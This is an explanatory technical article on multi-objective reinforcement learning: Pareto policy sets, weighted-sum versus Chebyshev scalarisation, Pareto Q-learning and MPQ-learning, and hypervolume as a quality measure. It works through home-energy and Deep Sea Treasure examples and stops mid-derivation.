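# Pareto policy sets and hypervolume methods in multi-objective reinforcement learning, and their use for moral trade-offs

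## Rewards with several components, and policies that cannot be ranked

Multi-objective reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent pursues several goals at once and receives a separate reward for each. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent receives a single number after each action and learns by trial and error to make the total as large as possible. That works well when one number captures what the designer cares about, as the score does in a video game. But many tasks have goals that can conflict. The operator of a water reservoir wants to generate power and supply farms without flooding the town downstream, and a doctor weighs a treatment's benefits against its side effects. One way of behaving may be better on one goal and worse on another, and the rewards alone do not determine which is preferable.

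A designer can ask for the user's preference first and train the agent to suit it. Alternatively, the agent can learn every policy that no other policy beats on all goals at once, and a person can choose among them afterwards. Some methods of the second kind use hypervolume, which measures the size of the region of outcomes that a set of policies dominates. Researchers have also applied these tools to conflicts between moral values, though people disagree about whether moral values should be included among the rewards.

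### Reinforcement learning with a single reward

The usual starting point is a Markov decision process, a model of an environment that moves from state to state. For example, an agent might control the heating and battery of a house. The state is everything relevant about the present moment, such as the indoor temperature, the battery's charge and the hour. The actions might be to heat, to charge or to wait. After each action, the agent receives a reward and the environment moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It is deterministic if it involves no randomness, and stochastic if it draws actions at random with given probabilities.

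The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of all future rewards, in which later rewards count for less:

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.9, a reward counts for about a third as much if it arrives ten steps later. Since the environment is partly random, the value of a policy is its expected return.

A Q-value is the expected return of taking a particular action in a particular state and following a given policy from then on. *Thinking in Trade-Offs* (Röpke, 2026) gives the example of a traffic light whose reward at each step is minus the number of waiting cars. Ten cars wait on the north–south road and four on the east–west road. A green phase clears its road, and then one new car joins each queue. The discount factor is 0.9. If the policy is to always serve the longer queue, the Q-value is −43.7 for a north–south green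 and −49.1 for an east–west green, so starting with north–south is better.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates Q-values from experience. After each step, it moves the Q-value of the action just taken towards the reward received plus the discounted Q-value of the best action in the next state. This assumes that one action is best, which may not be true when there are several rewards.

### Several rewards, and dominance

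A multi-objective Markov decision process changes one ingredient. The states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor stay as they were, but the reward becomes a vector with one number for each objective. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, define the value of a policy $\pi$ as

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\mathbf{r}_1 + \gamma\,\mathbf{r}_2 + \gamma^2\,\mathbf{r}_3 + \dots\right]$$

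where $\mathbf{r}_1$ is the first reward vector, $\mathbf{r}_2$ the second and so on, and the expectation averages over every source of chance: the starting state, the environment and the policy itself. This is the same expected discounted return as before, computed separately for each objective. The result is the policy's value vector.

Suppose the home-energy agent has two objectives, household comfort and environmental sustainability, and can follow three deterministic policies. Policy A heats sparingly and has the value vector (1, 4), with comfort listed first. Policy C keeps the house warm whatever the source of the electricity and has the value vector (4, 1). Policy B is a compromise between them, with the value vector (2, 2). These numbers are invented, but they illustrate most of the problems with ranking such policies.

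One vector Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. A is the best of the three policies on sustainability, followed by B and then C, and the order is reversed on comfort, so none dominates another. A fourth policy worth (2, 1) would be excluded because B dominates it, with the same comfort and more sustainability.

The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto set, and their value vectors form the Pareto front. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) also reserves "Pareto front" for the vectors, while Hayes and colleagues apply it to the policies. In this example, the Pareto set consists of A, B and C.

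Discarding dominated policies requires very little knowledge of the user. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) shows that it is safe for anyone who prefers more of an objective to less, other things being equal. Because it assumes so little, it cannot determine how much comfort a unit of sustainability is worth.

### Weighted sums never select B

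Choosing from a partial ordering requires a scalarisation function, which turns a value vector into a single number. If the function represents a particular user's preferences, it is that user's utility function. The most common kind is linear, which multiplies each objective's value by a weight and adds the results, with the weights summing to 1.

Let $w$ be the weight on comfort and $1-w$ the weight on sustainability. Then A scores $4 - 3w$, C scores $1 + 3w$, and B scores 2 whatever the weight. A and C both score 2.5 at equal weights, and at any other weight one of them scores more than 2.5, so B always scores at least half a point less than the better of the two.

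A convex coverage set is a set of policies that contains a best policy for every weighted sum. For the home-energy agent, A and C form such a set, so B is unnecessary. Röpke describes the set as the vectors that no weighted average of the other vectors dominates. This description also excludes B, because the equal average of A and C is (2.5, 2.5), which beats B on both objectives.

The absence of B matters because a household might well prefer it, as the only one of the three that avoids a score of 1 on either objective. Roijers and colleagues give a similar example from mining. One site yields only the first of two minerals, another yields only the second, and a third yields some of both but less overall. The owner may prefer the third because it keeps different clients supplied, even though no pair of prices would make it the most profitable. This preference makes sense, but it can't be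 expressed as a weighted sum.

If the agent tosses a coin between A and C, its expected value vector is (2.5, 2.5), so it doesn't need B if only expected values matter. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy* notes that when stochastic policies are allowed, the achievable value vectors of a finite problem form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents where a policy like B could lie. Roijers and colleagues conclude that a convex coverage set is then enough, because mixtures of its members supply the rest of the Pareto front.

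But the coin toss delivers (2.5, 2.5) only on average, and any particular run may still leave the household with A or C. Randomising may also be unacceptable in itself. Roijers and colleagues give the example of medical treatment, where choosing a patient's therapy by coin toss may be inappropriate.

Mixing also makes it harder to control which policy a weighted sum selects, because no choice of weights singles out the even mixture of A and C. At equal weights, A, C and every mixture of the two score exactly 2.5, and at any other weights either A or C scores higher than every mixture. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) illustrates this difficulty with a small two-objective problem.

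### The Chebyshev rule

Chebyshev scalarisation (some authors write "Tchebycheff") starts from an ideal point, here (4, 4), which combines the best comfort any of the policies offers with the best sustainability. No policy reaches it. For each policy, one takes the distance from the ideal on each objective, multiplies it by the weight of that objective and keeps only the largest result. The rule selects the policy for which that largest weighted distance is smallest:

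$$\min_{\pi} \; \max_i \; w_i\,|z_i - V_i^{\pi}|$$

with $z$ as the ideal point. The two rules part company at equal weights:

| Policy | Comfort | Sustainability | Weighted sum (higher is better) | Largest weighted distance to (4, 4) (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The rule now selects B for any weight on comfort between 2/5 and 3/5. It selects A below that range and C above it, so each of the three policies is selected for some weights. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* shows more generally that the Chebyshev rule can find every Pareto-optimal deterministic policy, while linear scalarisation can miss some. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022) credits Van Moffaert and colleagues with proposing the rule for multi-objective reinforcement learning in 2013.

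The drawback is that learning becomes harder. With a weighted sum, weighting the total reward gives the same result as adding up the weighted rewards, so a designer can convert each reward vector to a single number as it arrives and use an ordinary algorithm. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, by Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, does this for a self-driving car approaching a speed bump, with weights of 0.1 on speed, 0.5 on saving money and 0.4 on comfort. Braking earns (−0.4, 0.4, 2.1), a weighted sum of 1, while accelerating earns (5, −0.2, −1), a weighted sum of 0, so the car should brake.

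Under the Chebyshev rule, scoring each reward separately and adding the scores can give a different result from scoring the total return. Suppose the ideal point is (3, 3), both weights are 0.5, there is no discounting, and a policy receives the rewards (0, 3) and then (3, 0). The rewards sum to (3, 3), so the total return is at distance zero from the ideal. Scored separately, each reward is at distance 1.5, for a total of 3. Roijers and colleagues use this example, with a small extra term that breaks ties in favour of dominating policies, to show why methods that build up a return step by step, such as Q-learning, are no longer justified when the scalarisation is not linear.

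Several rewards may also require more complicated policies. With a single reward, there is always an optimal deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. Roijers and colleagues adapt a counterexample for several rewards from a 1982 paper by White. It has one state and three actions, worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). At a discount factor of 0.9, always taking the third action yields (10, 10). Alternating between the other two yields about (15.8, 14.2), which dominates it, but the agent must remember its last action to alternate. A search confined to deterministic policies without memory would keep the always-(1, 1) policy in its Pareto set and never find the alternating one.

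### Why learn a set of policies

Not everyone accepts that rewards need several components. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that maximising the expected sum of a single reward can capture everything we mean by goals and purposes. On that view, a designer should work out the trade-off, write it into the reward and train one policy. Roijers and colleagues answer that converting several rewards into one takes two steps, either of which can fail. Someone has to specify the scalarisation function, and the scalarised problem has to remain one in which rewards add up over time, which it does not in the Chebyshev example.

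The first often fails for more ordinary reasons. Roijers and colleagues describe a public transport system that trades travel time against pollution, where the price of pollution credits changes daily. Replanning the whole system every day may be infeasible, but planners can compute a set of policies once and pick the best one each day. They also consider a new train line that would speed up the network but spoil a beautiful view. Few people could put a number on the view, and a committee would not agree on one. Choosing between actual plans is easier than setting weights for hypothetical trade-offs, so decision analysts normally present the alternatives before they ask for preferences.

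Hayes and colleagues criticize the common practice of adjusting a single reward until the agent behaves acceptably. The engineer sees only the policies that the attempted rewards happen to produce, and doubling the reward for power output need not double the power. They consider it worse that the engineer ends up making a trade-off that someone else should make, such as the government responsible for a reservoir. They cite two studies of how to engage a wet clutch quickly and smoothly. The earlier study used one combined reward and got acceptable results. The later one tried several utility functions and found better policies. This is only one case, but it shows that an engineer who settles for acceptable results can miss a better option. Preferences can also change, as when a new government inherits its predecessor's plans for military equipment. An agent that has stored a set of policies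 can switch to another without learning from scratch.

These arguments do not all support learning the same set. If the user's preference is unknown or may change, but is certain to be a weighted sum, a convex coverage set is enough and learning B is unnecessary. Roijers and colleagues find that the full range of Pareto-optimal trade-offs is necessary only when the preference is not settled before learning, it might not be a weighted sum, and the policies must be deterministic.

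The field most commonly divides its methods by whether they learn one policy or many. A single-policy method learns one policy for a given preference, most often by reducing the rewards to one number (*TREX*, 2026). A multi-policy method learns a set of policies that covers different trade-offs and leaves the selection for later. According to Deschamps and colleagues, multi-policy methods require more computation but give the user more flexibility.

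The simplest multi-policy method is to run a single-policy method repeatedly with different weights. With weighted sums, this will find A and C for the home-energy agent but never B, however finely the weights are spaced. The alternative is to change the learning algorithm so that it stores several value vectors for each action, instead of the single number that Q-learning stores.

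## Pareto Q-learning: learning a whole set of policies at once

Douglas White described how to calculate with sets of value vectors in *Multi-objective infinite-horizon discounted Markov decision processes* (1982). His method is a form of dynamic programming, so it requires a complete model of the environment, including every transition probability and expected reward. An agent that learns by trial and error has no such model, so Van Moffaert and Nowé adapted White's method into Pareto Q-learning in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies* (2014). They believed it was the first algorithm of its kind that could learn the entire Pareto front, including policies like B that no weighted sum selects.

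### White's dynamic programme

Where ordinary Q-learning looks up the single best action in the next state, White's method keeps every value vector that no other dominates. In Van Moffaert and Nowé's notation, the set of value vectors for action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$Q_{set}(s,a) = \mathbf{R}(s,a) \oplus \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, V^{ND}(s')$$

$$V^{ND}(s') = ND\Big(\bigcup_{a'} Q_{set}(s',a')\Big)$$

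Here $\mathbf{R}(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward vector and $T(s'|s,a)$ is the probability of moving to $s'$. The operator $ND$ removes dominated vectors from a set, and $\oplus$ adds a vector to every member of a set. The calculation pools the vectors of all the actions in the next state, removes the dominated ones, discounts the rest and adds the immediate reward to each. It repeats this for every state and action until the sets stop changing.

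Suppose the home-energy agent reaches the evening with policies A, B and C still available, so the evening's set is {(1, 4), (2, 2), (4, 1)}. In the afternoon it can wait, which earns (0, 1) and always leads to that evening. Without discounting, the set for waiting is {(1, 5), (2, 3), (4, 2)}. The agent can also preheat the house, which is worth (3, 3) in total. This dominates waiting and then following B, which is worth (2, 3), so the afternoon's set is {(1, 5), (3, 3), (4, 2)}, even though B belongs in the evening's set.

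White also found that a policy can do better by taking the time step into account, as in the earlier example of alternating between two actions. A stationary policy always treats the same state in the same way, but in that example it can match the expected return of alternating if it takes the first action with a probability of about 0.53 at every step. Li and Czarnecki (2019), in *A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning*, cite a general proof by Chatterjee and colleagues that stationary policies are enough for Pareto optimality if they can randomise and all the objectives have the same discount factor. Time-dependent policies therefore matter most when randomising is unacceptable. Pareto Q-learning follows White in learning deterministic policies that may depend on time.

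### Updating a set from experience

Ordinary Q-learning updates one number at a time. For example, it might move an estimate from 10 to 10.4 when the latest experience gives a target of 14. Updating a set of vectors this way requires knowing which old vector to move towards which new one. The sets may also differ in size, with five vectors in an action's current set and six in the next state's.

Van Moffaert and Nowé explain that labelling the vectors does not solve this problem, because the sets keep changing. Under this scheme, the first time the agent takes an action, it labels each vector in the next state and copies the labels to the action's own set. On later visits, it updates the vectors with matching labels. But the agent may later try a new action in the next state and discover a vector that has no counterpart. A vector that once looked non-dominated may also turn out to be dominated,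 which leaves its counterpart without a target for its updates. Early in learning, when the estimates are poor, a vector can switch repeatedly between dominated and non-dominated, and the agent has to start learning it again each time.

Their solution is to store the immediate reward separately from the future. For each state and action, the agent keeps an average immediate reward vector, $\overline{\mathbf{R}}(s,a)$, and a set of non-dominated vectors from the next state, $ND_t(s,a)$. It combines them only when it needs the full set:

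$$\hat{Q}_{set}(s,a) \leftarrow \overline{\mathbf{R}}(s,a) \oplus \gamma\, ND_t(s,a)$$

When each action always leads to the same next state, one step of learning goes as follows:

1. The agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives the reward vector $\mathbf{r}$ and arrives in $s'$.
2. It pools the vectors of every action in $s'$, removes the dominated ones and stores the result as $ND_t(s,a)$, replacing the previous set.
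3. It moves $\overline{\mathbf{R}}(s,a)$ towards $\mathbf{r}$ by $(\mathbf{r} - \overline{\mathbf{R}}(s,a))/n$, where $n$ is the number of times it has taken that action in that state.

There is only one average reward vector, so it is always clear which vector to update. The agent replaces the whole future set instead of adjusting its members one at a time, so the set can gain or lose members. During learning, the agent mostly favours actions whose sets score well under one of three rules (hypervolume is one) and sometimes explores at random.

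### Following one policy from start to finish

After learning, a user picks a value vector from the set for the starting state, and the agent has to work out which actions will achieve it. Van Moffaert and Nowé illustrate this with a task that has two decisions and no discounting. The only action in the first state, $a$, earns (0.2, 0). In the second state, action $b$ earns (0.9, 0.5), $c$ earns (2.0, 0.4) and $d$ earns (0, 0.6), and then the episode ends. Three returns are therefore possible from the starting state: (1.1, 0.5), (2.2, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.6).

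Suppose the user wants (2.2, 0.4). The agent takes $a$, because there is no alternative, and then subtracts what $a$ earns on average:

$$(2.2,\ 0.4) - (0.2,\ 0) = (2.0,\ 0.4)$$

This is the return it still has to collect, so it takes $c$. In a longer task, it would repeat the subtraction after every action. With discounting, it would also divide the remainder by $\gamma$ to get the next target. It can do this because it records immediate rewards separately, since a full set for action $a$ would not show how much of each return comes from the first step.

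If the estimates have not settled, the target may not exactly match any vector. Van Moffaert and Nowé then choose the action whose vector has the smallest total difference from the target across all objectives. MORL-Baselines' software implementation, *Pareto Q-Learning*, has a default matching tolerance of 0.001.

An agent can end up with a dominated policy if it follows the simpler rule of taking any action that is non-dominated in the current state. Under this rule, the home-energy agent can wait in the afternoon, because waiting can lead to (1, 5) or (4, 2), and follow B in the evening, because neither A nor C dominates it. The total is then (2, 3), but preheating would have given (3, 3), which dominates it. Van Moffaert and Nowé make the same point with an 8 × 8 grid, where a path can follow part of one optimal route, switch to another where they meet, and end up on a route that is not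 optimal.

d’Almeida and Mossé (2026), in *Design Principles for Tabular Multi-Policy MORL in Infinite Horizons*, tested this in a version of Deep Sea Treasure, a grid world in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. Agents that chose at random among non-dominated actions produced many dominated returns. Agents that tracked a chosen policy recovered the full Pareto front.

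An agent that changes its balance of values midway faces the same problem. Suppose the household cares mainly about sustainability in the afternoon, so the agent waits, aiming for (1, 5). By the evening the household wants a compromise, and the agent switches to B, which is reasonable because preheating is no longer possible. But the day ends at (2, 3), with less comfort than preheating would have given and no more sustainability. An agent balancing two moral values could likewise do worse on one and no better on the other if it favoured first one and then the other.

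This is a reason to settle the balance before the episode starts, but not to refuse every later change. If the agent ignored the household's new preference, it would deliver (1, 5), which the household no longer wants. Choosing again from the evening's set guarantees that the rest of the day is non-dominated, but not that the whole day is.

### Random transitions, and an error in White's theorem

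When an action can lead to several next states, Pareto Q-learning keeps a separate average reward and a separate future set for each one. It also counts how often each state occurs. To evaluate the action, it takes one vector for each possible next state and averages them in proportion to the counts. With two possible next states, $s'$ and $s''$, the combination is

$$\frac{F^{s'}}{F^{s'}+F^{s''}}\,\hat{\mathbf{Q}}(s,a,s') + \frac{F^{s''}}{F^{s'}+F^{s''}}\,\hat{\mathbf{Q}}(s,a,s'')$$

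where $F^{s'}$ is the number of times the action has led to $s'$. For example, if an action has led to a sunny evening three times and a cloudy one once, the vectors (4, 0) for sun and (0, 4) for cloud combine to give (3, 1). The agent does this for every pairing of a sunny vector with a cloudy one. The counts amount to a small model of the environment, which the agent builds as it goes.

White's equations combine vectors in the same way. According to White's theorem, for a task with a fixed number of steps, the equations give exactly the Pareto front of the policies that depend only on the current state and the time. Mifrani (2023), in *A Counterexample and a Corrective to the Vector Extension*, showed that the equations can produce returns that none of these policies can achieve. Suppose the afternoon is sunny or cloudy by chance, and either can lead to the same cold night. The equations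 may combine a sunny plan that heats the house at night with a cloudy plan that does not. But a policy that depends only on the current state and the time has no record of the afternoon's weather, so it must do the same thing on both nights.

Mifrani's counterexample has two states, two actions and three decisions, which allow 64 policies of this kind. From one starting state, White's equations give 13 non-dominated vectors. A search through all 64 policies found that only six of these vectors are on the true front. No policy of this kind achieves the other seven, which include (30.0, −7.8).

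Mifrani proved that the equations are correct if policies can also depend on past states. In the example, there are 16,384 such policies, and their Pareto front consists of exactly those 13 vectors. White's original theorem is also correct if there are at most two decisions or if every action has a deterministic outcome.

Mifrani wrote about White's equations, but Pareto Q-learning combines vectors in the same way, so it probably has the same problem. This problem need not be serious for an agent that tracks its target. The remaining target can depend on which states the agent has visited, so it can serve as the memory that these policies need. The problem would matter more to a user who wanted a simple policy with one action for each state and time, because some of the returns the algorithm finds might not be achievable by any such policy.

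### The Pyramid and Pressurized Bountiful Sea Treasure experiments

Van Moffaert and Nowé tested Pareto Q-learning in two environments they introduced, averaging the results over 50 runs. To check whether the agent had learned the right vectors, they compared the hypervolume of the starting state's set with that of the true Pareto front. To check whether it could then obtain those vectors, they had it track every non-dominated vector in the set and measured the hypervolume of the average returns.

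The Pyramid is a grid with random transitions. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and moves up, down, left or right. Its chosen move succeeds with probability 0.95, and otherwise it moves to a random neighbouring cell. Each step gives a reward of about -1 on both objectives, with a little random noise. When the agent reaches a final cell, its reward is that cell's horizontal position on the first objective and its vertical position on the second. The Pareto front is a straight line.

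The hypervolume of the learned vectors quickly approached that of the true front under all three rules for choosing actions. After about a hundred iterations, the simplest rule, which treats all non-dominated actions equally, did slightly better than the others. The other two continued to rank actions that were equally Pareto-optimal, so the agent neglected some of them and stopped updating their estimates. Tracking also worked, in that the agent's average return moved closer to the vector the user had selected as it repeated a policy, though the return from any single run could still differ from that vector.

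In Pressurized Bountiful Sea Treasure, a submarine searches a 10 × 11 grid containing ten treasures, with the more valuable ones further away. The environment has no randomness and three objectives: finding a valuable treasure, taking little time and avoiding water pressure, which increases with depth. The best way to reach any treasure is to take a shortest route that stays at the surface for as long as possible, so there are ten Pareto-optimal policies, one for each treasure. The three rules performed almost identically, and the returns from tracking almost matched the learned vectors.

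These experiments show that the algorithm can handle random transitions and a third objective. They do not test its main advantage over weighted sums, because neither front has a concave region where a policy like B could lie. The front in the original Deep Sea Treasure has one, and Pareto Q-learning eventually found all ten optimal policies there, while weighted sums converged on two.

### What the algorithm cannot do

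Van Moffaert and Nowé designed Pareto Q-learning for episodic tasks, which always come to an end. If an agent can keep returning to the same state, it can choose differently on each visit, and the number of policies to store can grow very large. They suggest requiring the agent to take the same action every time it returns to a state, an idea that Wiering and de Jong had applied to White's method. But this would exclude the time-dependent policies that White had shown to be useful.

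The algorithm also needs a table with an entry for every state-action pair. This is practical for a grid of 110 cells but not for a robot whose states are camera images. Reymond and Nowé's Pareto-DQN later replaced the table with neural networks.

Van Moffaert and Nowé do not formally prove that the algorithm converges. They argue that it should, because White's repeated calculation of non-dominated sets converges and so do the average rewards, provided that the agent tries every action often enough in every state. This is plausible, but Mifrani found that with random transitions, the sets White's equations produce may not be the Pareto front for the policies the user has in mind.

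*Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) uses single-objective solvers to find the front. Its method is guaranteed to converge, and at each step it gives an upper limit on how far away any undiscovered solution can be. *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (Mifrani and Noll, 2025) gives an exact method for problems where the model is known and the number of steps is fixed. It turns the task into a linear programme and lists every Pareto-optimal deterministic policy.

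### MPQ-learning and later versions

Ruiz-Montiel, Mandow and Pérez-de-la-Cruz (2017), in *A Temporal Difference Method for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, returned to the idea of matching individual vectors. Their algorithm, MPQ-learning, attaches a set of pointers to each vector. Each pointer identifies a vector in a possible next state to use in updates. The algorithm also has explicit rules for cases where simple labels fail. If a new vector appears in the next state, it creates a counterpart for it. If a vector there becomes dominated, it deletes the vectors that depend on it.

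In their worked example, an action in state 1 leads at random to state 2 or state 3. State 2 offers two options, with rewards of (1000, 2000) and (2000, 1000), and each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way to its target. After the agent tries the first option, state 2 has an estimate of (100, 200), and on the next visit state 1 gets an estimate of (10, 20). The agent then tries the second option, which adds an estimate of (200, 100) to state 2. The next time the agent moves from state 1 to state 2, state 1's existing estimate rises to (19, 38) and it gains a second estimate of (20, 10). When the action leads to state 3 instead, with a reward of (1000, 1000), the agent updates both estimates, to (117.1, 134.2) and (118, 109). After learning, the agent carries out a policy by following the pointers, without subtracting rewards.

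Ruiz-Montiel and colleagues compared MPQ-learning with repeated runs of ordinary Q-learning under different weighted sums. They trained 100 agents with each method on four versions of Deep Sea Treasure that differed in their treasure values, and counted the steps until each method had found every solution it could reach.

| Version | Pareto-optimal solutions | Within reach of weighted sums | Average steps, weighted sums | Average steps, MPQ-learning |
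|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 2 | 1.07 million | 1.26 million |
| DST-2 | 8 | 3 | 14.8 million | 23.9 million |
| DST-3 | 10 | 5 | 5.9 million | 4.6 million |
| DST-4 | 10 | 10 | 15.6 million | 6.3 million |

MPQ-learning found the whole front in every version. It was slower than the weighted-sum procedure in the first two, but that procedure could find only two or three solutions there. In DST-4, where both methods could find all ten, MPQ-learning needed less than half as many steps. One likely reason is that the weighted-sum procedure needs $2n-1$ separate runs to find $n$ solutions, or 19 runs for ten, while MPQ-learning learns all of them from the same experience. Ruiz-Montiel and colleagues suggest that this advantage grows with the proportion of solutions that weighted sums can reach, but four versions of one game are not much evidence. They left tests with random transitions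 and a full formal analysis for future work.

MPQ-learning wastes computation on policies that loop. In *Pruning Dominated Policies in Multiobjective Pareto Q-learning* (2018), Mandow and Pérez-de-la-Cruz describe an agent that can leave a state for a return of (−2, 1) or stay for another step with a reward of (−1, 0). Leaving immediately is best. But all estimates start at zero, and after one update each, the estimate is (−0.2, 0.1) for leaving and (−0.12, 0.01) for staying once before leaving. Staying looks better on the first objective only because the agent has not yet learned its full return. The algorithm therefore keeps that policy, and soon adds policies that stay twice, three times and so on.

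Their revised version, MPQ2, suspends a dominated vector and everything that depends on it, and a suspended vector cannot generate new ones. In the largest of six tasks based on Deep Sea Treasure, MPQ2 reduced the average training time from about 50,000 steps to 18,400. However, the average peak number of stored vectors rose from about 7,800 to 30,700, because MPQ2 never deletes any.

d’Almeida and Mossé extended the pointer approach to tasks that never end. Without discounting, a longer path can appear to dominate a shorter one simply because it has had more steps in which to collect rewards. Discounting would keep the totals finite, but it gives more weight to early rewards and can therefore change which trade-offs are on the Pareto front. They instead limit the length of each path and treat length as an extra objective during learning, so that a short path survives until the agent can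 compare it fairly. The agent then reports the average reward per step.

They tested this on Deep Sea Treasure, with the submarine returning to the start after each treasure, in 20 runs of 10,000 training steps each. The time-dependent policies recovered the whole Pareto front, while the stationary ones covered only the part that weighted sums can reach. They did not run MPQ-learning, but as a stand-in they switched off one of their own method's safeguards, and the hypervolume was significantly lower. This suggests the safeguard helps, but it is only indirect evidence about how MPQ-learning would perform.

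## Hypervolume: how it scores policies and steers learning

Two learning algorithms may find different sets of policies for the same task, and often neither set dominates the other. Van Moffaert and Nowé compared sets by their hypervolume and also had the agent use it during learning to decide which action to try next. Both uses reduce a set of vectors to one number, which requires some of the judgements that a Pareto set lets people postpone.

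### Measuring the dominated region

Plot the home-energy agent's three policies with comfort on the horizontal axis and sustainability on the vertical axis. Then draw a rectangle from a reference point, here (0, 0), to each value vector. The rectangle for policy A is 1 wide and 4 high, and it contains every outcome above the reference point that A matches or beats on both objectives. Hypervolume is the area that the rectangles cover together, with overlaps counted once. For a set of value vectors $P$ and a reference point $r$, it is

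$$HV(P; r) = \Lambda\Big(\bigcup_{p \in P} [r, p]\Big)$$

where $[r, p]$ is the box with $r$ and $p$ at opposite corners, and $\Lambda$ is area for two objectives, volume for three and so on.

Each of the three rectangles has an area of 4, but they overlap, so together they cover less than 12. Up to a comfort of 1, A's rectangle is the tallest and covers an area of 4. Between 1 and 2, B's is the tallest and adds 2. Between 2 and 4, only C's remains, and it adds 2. The hypervolume is therefore 8.

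A policy's contribution is the amount the total would fall without it. Without A, the other two policies cover 6, so A contributes 2, and by symmetry so does C. Without B, A and C cover 7, so B contributes only 1. The contributions sum to 5 because the other 3 units lie in more than one rectangle. Many algorithms improve a set one policy at a time, so they need to know what a new vector $v$ would add. *Multi-Objective Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2025) calls this the hypervolume improvement:

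$$HVI_r(v, P) = HV(P \cup \{v\}; r) - HV(P; r)$$

Computing exact hypervolume takes much more computation as the number of objectives grows, so researchers sometimes estimate it with random points. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026), a paper on controlling humanoid robots, rescales every objective to run from 0 to 1 and draws 200,000 random points. The estimate is the proportion of points that at least one of 50 value vectors matches or beats on every objective. In the home-energy example, about half of the random points between (0, 0) and (4, 4) would land in the dominated region, which covers 8 of the 16 units of area.

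### Dominance and hypervolume

Hypervolume is popular largely because it is strictly monotonic with Pareto dominance, meaning that if one set dominates another, it has the larger hypervolume. One set dominates another if, for every policy in the second set, the first has one at least as good on every objective, and the reverse is not true. For example, if better insulation raised B from (2, 2) to (2, 3), the hypervolume would rise from 8 to 9. Van Moffaert and Nowé describe hypervolume as the only quality measure known to have this property. No set of achievable policies can therefore score higher than the full Pareto front. A set that lacks part of the front must score lower, as long as the missing vectors are above the reference point on every objective.

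However, a larger hypervolume does not imply dominance. A single policy worth (3, 3) would score 9, more than A, B and C together, but it dominates only B. A household that cared only about comfort would still prefer C. In *Hyperparameter Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Felten, Gareev and colleagues (2023) likewise warn that one well-placed point can score highly while a front with many points scores poorly.

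For this reason, some researchers also report how evenly the policies are spread. Park and Sung (2025), in *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use a measure called sparsity. They sort the policies' values on each objective, square the gaps between neighbours, add up the squares and divide by one less than the number of policies. A, B and C have a sparsity of 5, while A and C alone have 18. Lower sparsity is better, but a cluster of poor policies would also have low sparsity, so the measure is useful only alongside a measure of quality.

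### What the reference point decides

If the reference point drops from (0, 0) to (−5, −5), the contributions of A, B and C change from 2, 1 and 2 to 12, 1 and 12. B's contribution stays the same because the region that only B covers is a 1-by-1 square bounded by A and C. The region that only A covers is 2 high and extends left to the reference point, so its width grows from 1 to 6. C's region grows downwards in the same way. A lower reference point therefore increases the contributions of the policies at the ends of the front.

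A high reference point can remove all credit for A and C. If it is set at (1, 1), A's rectangle has no width and C's has no height, so only B contributes to the hypervolume. Adding A to a set that contains only B would then leave the hypervolume unchanged, even though A gives the household a new option that some people would prefer.

Van Moffaert and Nowé recommend setting the reference point to the worst value any policy could have on each objective. *Multi-Objective Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* notes that the usual choice is slightly below the worst possible value, so that an extreme policy still gets some credit. But if the home-energy agent could leave the heating off all winter, the worst possible comfort might be far below anything the household would consider. A reference point that low would make the score depend mostly on the extremes.

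The reference point can also act as a minimum requirement. Park and Sung test agents that land a simulated spacecraft, with one objective for landing safely and four others, including fuel and time. They set the reference point at 0 for landing, where a crash scores negative, and at −100 for each of the others. A policy with a negative expected landing score adds nothing to the hypervolume, however little fuel it uses. This is sensible for a spacecraft, but it builds in the judgement that no fuel saving can make up for a poor landing record.

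### One policy and the Nash product

A single policy has nothing to overlap with, so its hypervolume is the product of its gains over the reference point:

$$HV(\{\mathbf{V}^\pi\}; r) = (V_1^\pi - r_1)(V_2^\pi - r_2)\cdots(V_m^\pi - r_m)$$

This holds as long as the policy is at least as good as the reference point on each of the $m$ objectives. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed the same product for bargaining problems, arguing that two people should choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without an agreement. Here the objectives correspond to the bargainers, and the reference point corresponds to the outcome without an agreement. The product favours balanced gains, so gains of 3 and 3 beat gains of 1 and 5, although both pairs sum to 6.

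Whether A, B or C is the most balanced depends on where the gains start:

| Reference point | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4 | 4 | 4 | All tie |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.75 | 2.25 | 1.75 | B |
| (−1, −1) | 10 | 9 | 10 | A and C |
| (0, −1) | 5 | 6 | 8 | C |

The policies are the same in every row. To see why the ranking changes, write the reference point as $(-s, -t)$ and multiply out the product:

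$$(V_1 + s)(V_2 + t) = V_1V_2 + tV_1 + sV_2 + st$$

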